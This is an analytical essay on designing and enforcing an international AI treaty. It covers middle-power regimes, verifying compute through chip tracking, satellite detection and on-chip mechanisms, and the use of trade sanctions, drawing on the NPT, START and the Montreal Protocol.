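Critics fear that special rules for leading firms and states will help them stay ahead. The evidence from banking is mixed. Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt (2015), in *The Perennial Challenge to Counter Too-Big-to-Fail in Banking*, found that new international rules lowered the value of the banks they covered, but that official designation as globally important partly offset the loss. This is possibly because investors took designation as a sign that governments would not let those banks fail. Being listed as a frontier developer might similarly reassure a company's customers and attract government contracts.

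The effect on competitors depends largely on whether a rule gives the leaders an extra duty or an exclusive permission. An extra duty such as a surcharge makes it more expensive to be large but doesn't restrict smaller competitors, while a permission that only existing leaders hold keeps competitors out.

Control over amendments can entrench leaders as well. Any change to the NPT needs a majority of all parties that includes all five nuclear powers and every party on the IAEA's board at the time. Any one of the nuclear powers can therefore block a change that almost every other party wants. The United States and China would probably demand a similar veto in an AI treaty, and other states might have to agree to get them to join. The other states could limit the harm by exempting routine decisions from the veto, such as the yearly revision of a threshold.

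### A regime without the United States or China

Several proposals from late 2026 would have "middle powers" act first. These are countries that have large economies or useful expertise but can't match the United States or China alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that together they can keep some control over technology.

The main proposal relies on conditional market access. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to allow only models that have passed mandatory tests and independent audits into their markets. These countries would also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents, and agree on "red lines" before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

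The combined market of countries other than the United States and China gives them influence over AI developers. Those two produce a little over two fifths of the world's output, so most of a global developer's potential customers are elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice and stayed in the European market.

But many of these countries depend on the companies they would regulate. *Capability club*, from the European think tank ECFR, puts the American and Chinese share of the world's supercomputing capacity at around 90 per cent. In 2024 the two countries released 73 cutting-edge models, while the rest of the world released 13. The Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, Aerdts (2026), confirmed to parliament that European users lost access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 solely because of an American decision that Europeans had no say in and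 no right to appeal.

A threat to refuse a model is weak if refusing would hurt the buyer more than the seller. ECFR's proposal to pool money and develop models together would therefore strengthen the market strategy, although catching up would be very expensive. The Netherlands also has influence through ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. But the machines contain American components, so the United States could retaliate.

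The group isn't yet united either. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the September statement by Norway, Finland and others as "just a call to action". Japan and India, which LaForge and Orr count on, did not join the statement. Neither did Britain, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to lead work on a global agreement and the country will chair the G20 in 2027.

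A middle-power regime would still be worth having for models that companies sell abroad. It could require tests before sale, train independent evaluators and collect incident reports, and its standards might later form the basis of a wider treaty. The NPT operated without France and China until 1992, but it included both superpowers from the start, whereas a middle-power regime would lack both the United States and China. If the main danger comes from models that American or Chinese developers train for their own use, the regime would mostly help its members prepare for an accident.

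### When unequal rules last

Unequal rules that lasted have usually offered something to the side that accepts more restrictions. States that agreed not to build nuclear weapons received access to reactor technology and, in many cases, a superpower's protection. Large banks receive no comparable reward for following stricter rules, but their home regulators require them to comply. Those regulators have a reason to cooperate with each other, because a foreign bank's failure could damage their own economies.

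A published criterion also helps, because anyone can check whether a state tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 or how a bank's score compares with the limit. Without a published criterion, a company can suspect that officials chose it for political reasons, as happened with the American order against Anthropic.

It also matters whether states and firms can change class, and the two regimes differ most on this. UniCredit left the banking list in 2023, when China's Bank of Communications joined it. Under the NPT, a state can change class only by giving up its weapons, as South Africa did before it joined in 1991. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974 and can never join as a nuclear power, however it behaves. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters instead exempted India from their trade restrictions, which rewarded it for staying outside the treaty.

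The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had the first two features but not the third. It limited American, British and Japanese battleships in the ratio 5:5:3, and in return Japan received a promise that the others would not fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific. Japanese officers resented the lower figure, and in 1934, when the other powers would not grant equality, Japan gave notice that it would leave. Japan's plans for expansion in Asia probably mattered more than the ratio, but the ratio was easy for the treaty's opponents to attack. The Montreal Protocol, which gave developing countries extra time to comply, combined all three features.

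The NPT has lasted more than half a century without a way for states to move into its nuclear-weapon category. Still, a fixed cutoff date would suit AI badly, because a state without a frontier developer today might have one in two years. The IAEA's board is more flexible. Wasil and colleagues note that 13 of its 35 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology. The board reviews that group every year, and India has long held a seat although it remains outside the NPT. An AI organisation could likewise reassess each state yearly and give a state that acquired a frontier developer more votes and stricter duties.

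## How would breaches be found and punished?

Stricter duties give the states and companies bound by them more to gain from cheating. Other governments have to notice a breach, agree that it happened and punish it. A company's home regulator can fine it or withdraw its licence, but this doesn't help if the regulator ignores the breach or the state itself runs the forbidden project. In those cases other states have to impose the penalty, mainly by refusing to trade.

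### Inside companies and data centres

A national regulator can have the most direct access to a developer, because a statute can let it demand records, question staff and repeat safety tests. But governments have mostly relied on what companies tell them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain all depended on companies' self-reported compute figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

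Employees can expose some breaches that other checks miss, since the people who work on an undeclared training run know about it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the US Congress protect whistleblowers. They also describe the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill that would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

International inspectors at a data centre can count the chips, read the electricity meters and compare both with what the operator declared. Ansari considers such visits possible today, although they need a lot of staff. Meter readings can show that the machines are busy but not what they are running, because a climate simulation can use as much power as training a language model.

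Software that recognises training runs would help, but it would also raise false alarms. Suppose inspectors examine 10,000 large computing jobs, of which 200 are undeclared training runs, and their software classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It flags 190 of the 200 training runs, but also 490 of the 9,800 other jobs. Nearly three quarters of its alarms are false, so inspectors would need a second kind of evidence before accusing anyone. Ansari adds that researchers have not systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their training runs as other work.

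### Finding a hidden data centre

Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about, as the IAEA learned in Iraq. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. The proposals offer much more help with supervising declared sites than with finding undeclared ones.

Chip records identify owners better than locations. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the large data centres it has located hold only 15 per cent of the total. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million chips to China, and the rest belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

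Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. The table gives the signs that Koopmanschap and Barten describe for sites of different sizes, measured in Nvidia H100 chips. The last column uses the chip speed from the earlier examples.

| Chips | Power | What an outsider might notice | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers beside a fairly small building | 29 days |
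| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 289 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Very little; the site fits in a 12-metre container | About 8 years |

In one test, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images and missed all four below that size. This is a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the test sites had not been concealed. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A site with 100,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days.

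The compute threshold affects how easily a state can cheat. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and the model would be long out of date by then. The same site could pass MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, so inspectors would have reason to search many more buildings under a low limit.

New chips are easier to control than old ones because their production depends on TSMC, ASML and the three firms that make the specialised memory. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a declared site, a state could hide only the chips it already had when it joined the agreement. Those chips would gradually fall behind newer ones, although better algorithms would let them do more.

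### Checks built into the chips

Ansari lists 20 ways to use hardware to monitor, verify or enforce rules on AI, and rates how close each is to working. Some get two ratings because a simple version is ready before a secure one.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, site inspections, export controls |
| Near-term engineering | Customer identity checks, a chip registry, software that checks a chip's location |
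| Needs research and development | Secure counters for a chip's operations, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments approve them cryptographically |

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds is at most 600 km from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

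To prove how it trained a model, a developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals during training. An inspector would then rerun a few segments of the training, perhaps on a computer that both sides trust, and check whether the results match the saved copies. Researchers have not yet shown that this method is secure and affordable for a frontier model.

An off-switch makes a chip depend on a coded permission that expires. In one design, a chip without a current permission runs at 1 per cent of its normal speed. A regulator could stop a smuggled chip from being useful without knowing where it was.

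A domestic regulator can do a lot with methods that already work. It has legal power over compute providers, so it can demand their billing records and prosecute them for lying. A treaty body has to consider that a government might help its companies lie, so it needs evidence that is difficult for a state to forge, such as readings from secure counters inside the chips. Apart from site inspections, most methods of getting such evidence need years of research.

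Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers started in early 2027, the chips would be common between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari expects the leverage that comes from concentrated chip manufacturing to weaken sometime between about 2032 and 2036, so by the time the checks are ready, no one might have enough leverage to require them. These dates are rough, and the readiness ratings are one researcher's reading of the public literature.

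The chips would not have to be tamper-proof. A government laboratory could probably alter a single chip, but altering thousands would be very expensive and could leave marks for inspectors to find. A secret weakness in the design would be worse, because every chip would have it. An off-switch also gives whoever controls it power over another country's economy. Ansari expects many states to refuse chips that a foreign government can turn off.

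### How much would inspectors have to see?

The START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons partly address the problem of secrecy. Wasil and colleagues describe how, under the first treaty, each side kept inspectors at certain missile plants around the clock. They could examine any vehicle or container big enough to hold a banned item. This let them check what left the plant without studying how a missile worked.

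A chip count would also be discreet, but it can't show whether a developer skipped a safety test. Secure areas inside a chip might eventually prove that the test took place without exposing the model. At the time of Ansari's review, those on AI chips did not yet work across several chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

Both sides would also have to trust the hardware that produces the proof, and a Chinese inspector has little reason to trust an American chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes checking the data that pass between a data centre and the outside world. This gives inspectors raw evidence about how the centre uses its computing power, but it can't reveal an undeclared centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines checks on the chips, checks outside them and methods that rely on people,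 such as whistleblower programmes, so a failure in any one is less serious.

Military sites remain the hardest case. An enemy could also use a register of a country's largest data centres to choose bombing targets. Inspections last only as long as both governments allow them. Russia stopped American inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. Both countries said they would stay within the limits on warheads, but neither could then inspect the other's sites.

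### The sceptics' case

Some security analysts think that an AI treaty with China would be worse than none. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that American courts would make American companies obey the treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies could ignore it. They also argue that China would gain by slowing everyone else down, because it is behind in some important areas. They compare the breaches they expect from China with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet breaches of arms control agreements.

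They also share the objection that AI is too general to give inspectors anything useful to count. They disclose in a footnote that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the article containing this argument, and that they edited it.

The argument about counting is strong against a treaty that bans harmful uses of AI, but weaker against a limit on very large training runs, which need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Dodge and Hochberg would rather the United States and its allies deny China chips, cloud services and manufacturing tools. But that policy also depends on knowing where the chips go, and they admit the current controls leak.

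Their distrust of the Chinese government is harder to answer. Inspections could reduce the need for trust, but only if China let the inspectors in. The Versailles example supports a different worry. The other powers knew that Germany was rearming but lacked the will to stop it, so better detection would not have solved the problem.

### Making enforcement the default

Trager and colleagues propose punishing states mainly by restricting their access to markets. Countries would pass domestic laws banning imports of AI products from states that the IAIO has not certified. They could also refuse to export chips and models to those states. Sanctions in aviation and shipping already work similarly.

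The usual difficulty is that each country would rather let the others do the punishing. Suppose state A's regulator stops enforcing the rules and A loses its certificate. State B buys a lot of software from A, and its own companies will suffer if it stops. If B keeps buying while everyone else stops, B gets the software and still benefits from the pressure on A. Every other customer can reason the same way, so A may escape punishment.

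Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. To be certified, B would need a law banning imports from uncertified states. If B dropped the ban, it would lose its own certificate and its access to the other members' markets, so it could spare A only by persuading those members to change the rules. Enforcement normally requires governments to organise, but here it would happen unless they organised to prevent it.

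This arrangement would be harder to start, because countries would have to promise in advance to punish important trading partners. It might also collapse quickly. Trager and colleagues warn that if a few large markets left, or even one, a series of others could follow.

### When does the threat of lost exports work?

A simple model shows how many countries have to take part. A state complies if

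*p* × *s* × *R* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that others detect a breach, and *s* is the share of the state's export market that would then refuse its AI products. *R* is the state's yearly revenue from exporting those products, and *C* is its yearly cost of complying, both in billions of dollars.

Suppose a state earns 20 from exports, would pay 3 to comply and has a 50 per cent chance of getting caught if it cheats. If caught, it loses its sales to the countries that enforce the agreement, which buy a share *s* of its exports. The expected loss from cheating is 0.5 × *s* × 20, or 10*s*, so the state complies if those countries buy more than 30 per cent of its exports.

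A second state earns 50 from exports, but compliance would cost it 40 because it would have to give up a large lead. Its expected loss from a breach is 25*s*, which is only 25 even if every customer takes part, so no value of *s* is enough to deter the state. If detection were certain, the customers taking part would need to make up more than 80 per cent of its market.

In the model, one country's departure can also lead to others. If participating countries buy 35 per cent of a state's exports, that state complies. If a country that buys 10 per cent leaves, the share falls to 25 per cent and the state has no reason to stay. When it leaves, the coalition loses its market too, which weakens the pressure on the next state.

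The model leaves out several things that could change the result:

- **False accusations.** If a state that complies still has a 20 per cent chance of punishment, complying reduces its risk by only 30 percentage points. The first state then needs *s* above 0.5.
- **Duration.** If one year of cheating led to four years of lost exports, the second state would comply with *s* above 0.4.
- **Profit.** Losing $20 billion of revenue costs a state less than $20 billion, because its companies also stop paying to produce those exports.
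- **The cost of punishing.** Customers lose a product they wanted, and the offender may retaliate.
- **Security.** A government that believes AI will decide the next war may not care about export revenue at all.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is the best-known case of trade restrictions that helped to bring almost every country into an agreement. It took effect in 1989 and limited chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. Members had to ban imports of these chemicals from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. They later banned imports from non-members of certain products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

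South Korea, a large exporter of electrical goods, joined in 1992. The threat of losing markets probably influenced it and other latecomers, but the treaty also made joining easier. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the main chemicals per person each year got a ten-year grace period, and a fund paid for much of their switch to alternatives. Every UN member has now joined, and countries have phased out about 98 per cent of the chemicals.

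CFC smuggling grew in the 1990s because rich countries were banning the chemicals while developing countries still allowed them. In 1997, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to require licenses for imports and exports of the chemicals. A government could then compare its records with those of its trading partners, much as governments do with narcotics.

Atmospheric measurements also helped to enforce the treaty. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although its production should have stopped in 2010. Measurements in South Korea and Japan helped to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government took action against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. This method would not work for an undeclared AI training run, which releases nothing that a monitoring station in another country can measure.

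Limiting CFCs was also easier than limiting AI in other ways. The United States and the European Community, which produced a large share of the world's CFCs, supported the treaty from the start, whereas the countries with the most advanced AI have not agreed to limit it. Chemical companies could also develop substitutes for CFCs, but no substitute for advanced AI offers the same military or commercial advantage.

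The treaty's members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Trager and colleagues would let states restrict goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, which raises the same difficulty. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car door. A ban on the models themselves, or on access to them over the internet, would be far easier to apply.

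### Do treaties with enforcement work better?

Research on treaties in general gives some support to the emphasis on enforcement. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined 224 studies of what treaties had achieved and statistically analysed the 82 better ones.

In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman found that treaties had mostly failed to achieve their aims. The exceptions were agreements on trade and finance, which consistently had the effects governments intended. In other fields, such as the environment and security, enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed able to improve a treaty's results, so Poirier and Hoffman advise governments to use them more.

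Trager and colleagues cite this research in support of trade sanctions, but it supports them only weakly. Trade agreements may succeed because exporters on both sides want them to, which doesn't show that a trade ban would make an AI safety treaty succeed. The finding on enforcement is more relevant, but governments may accept enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to comply with. The 224 studies also cover a tiny fraction of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence.

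According to *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, Hoffman and his co-authors found that successful treaties depend on social pressure and shared norms as well as long-term legal processes. An AI treaty might therefore change some governments' behaviour even before it had strong sanctions.

### Can governments deny an offender chips?

Lost exports matter little to a state that builds AI for its own use, but it still needs chips. If it would lose chips worth *D*, the condition becomes *p* × (*s* × *R* + *D*) > *C*. For the second state in the example, with 60 per cent of its customers taking part, *D* would have to exceed $50 billion a year. Denying chips also makes the forbidden training harder, even if the penalty does not deter the state.

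American controls on chip sales to China show that this method can expose smuggling but does not stop all of it. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Supermicro about the destination of servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

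If those 140,000 chips were as fast as the one in the earlier examples and were all in one data centre, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in three weeks. But smugglers sell to many buyers, and the chips vary in speed. Ansari reports that Belfield thinks the controls have mostly worked and diversion has been fairly small. That may be true of the market as a whole, but a small amount of smuggling can still defeat a treaty that tries to prevent a single dangerous model.

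Renting is another way around the controls. Dodge and Hochberg cite a 2024 Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents, in which at least eleven organisations sought access to restricted American chips through cloud services. Chinese customers also reached OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud after OpenAI closed its own service to them. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres covers large-scale renting, but it is too new for anyone to judge its effect.

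The country that imposes export controls can also loosen them. On the day the prosecutors announced their case, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, one of the chips in that case, to approved customers in China. A treaty could make such reversals less likely. Trager and colleagues note that existing export control groups have a "no undercut" policy, which stops a buyer who has been refused by one member from buying from another.

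Denying a target chips also gives it a reason to make its own. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls speed up a rival's industry and very loose controls let the rival evade them. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the current advantage has a half-life of five to ten years.

### Would world trade law allow these sanctions?

WTO rules generally forbid members from banning each other's goods or treating one member worse than another. They allow exceptions, including measures necessary to protect life or health, as long as these are not arbitrary or a disguised way to protect domestic companies. Trager and colleagues think AI restrictions could qualify. Judges would weigh how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

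A ban on untested frontier models would have a fair chance of being allowed under WTO rules. A ban on every product designed with the help of such a model would be harder to justify, because it would restrict far more trade and contribute much less to safety. Basing either ban on an international standard would help, since WTO rules favour such standards. Access to a model over the internet probably counts as a service, and a country's obligations on services depend partly on which markets it has promised to open.

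The American shrimp dispute suggests how to design the certificate. After losing the case in 1998, the United States began to accept foreign programmes that protected sea turtles about as well as its own, and it tried to negotiate an agreement with the affected countries. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted the revised rules in 2001. An AI scheme should therefore recognise regulators that achieve the same level of safety by other means and give excluded states a real chance to qualify.

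Governments could also rely on the exception for "essential security interests". The text lets a state take action that "it considers necessary", but a WTO panel ruled in 2019 that it could still examine whether a war or similar emergency existed. In 2022, other panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States appealed, and the rulings never took effect because the Appellate Body no longer functions. A large country can therefore often ignore WTO law, and smaller countries that want to sanction it have more to fear from its retaliation than from a WTO ruling.

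### When the offender is too large to punish

The second state in the model could be the United States or China. Other countries can't make either comply through lost exports alone, but they have other options.

They could ask for less by narrowing the treaty. If the second state then lost 10 instead of 40 by complying, it would comply whenever *s* was above 0.4. For example, a leading state would lose much less from a ban on releasing the weights of models that can help to make biological weapons than from a cap on all large training runs.

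Other countries could also punish companies instead of their home state. A developer with offices, customers and bank accounts abroad can lose them even if its home government protects it. The European Commission's fines work this way. Such penalties would have little effect on a military laboratory or a company that sells only at home.

The United States and China could rely mainly on reciprocity, as the parties to START did. Each would limit its own projects only while the other did the same. If American restraint were worth 100 to China and cheating would save China 40, a 50 per cent chance of getting caught would make cheating a bad bet, because the expected loss would be 50. But the threat of ending restraint works only if the United States learns of the breach in time to catch up. A site with 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, so a yearly inspection might come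 far too late. Fist and colleagues want governments to speed up work on verification technology so that countries can make agreements without trusting each other.

Some strategists expect rivals to use force. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could deter a dangerous bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centres. Such threats require no treaty or large export market, but they do require reliable intelligence about what a data centre is doing, and a false alarm could start a war between nuclear powers.
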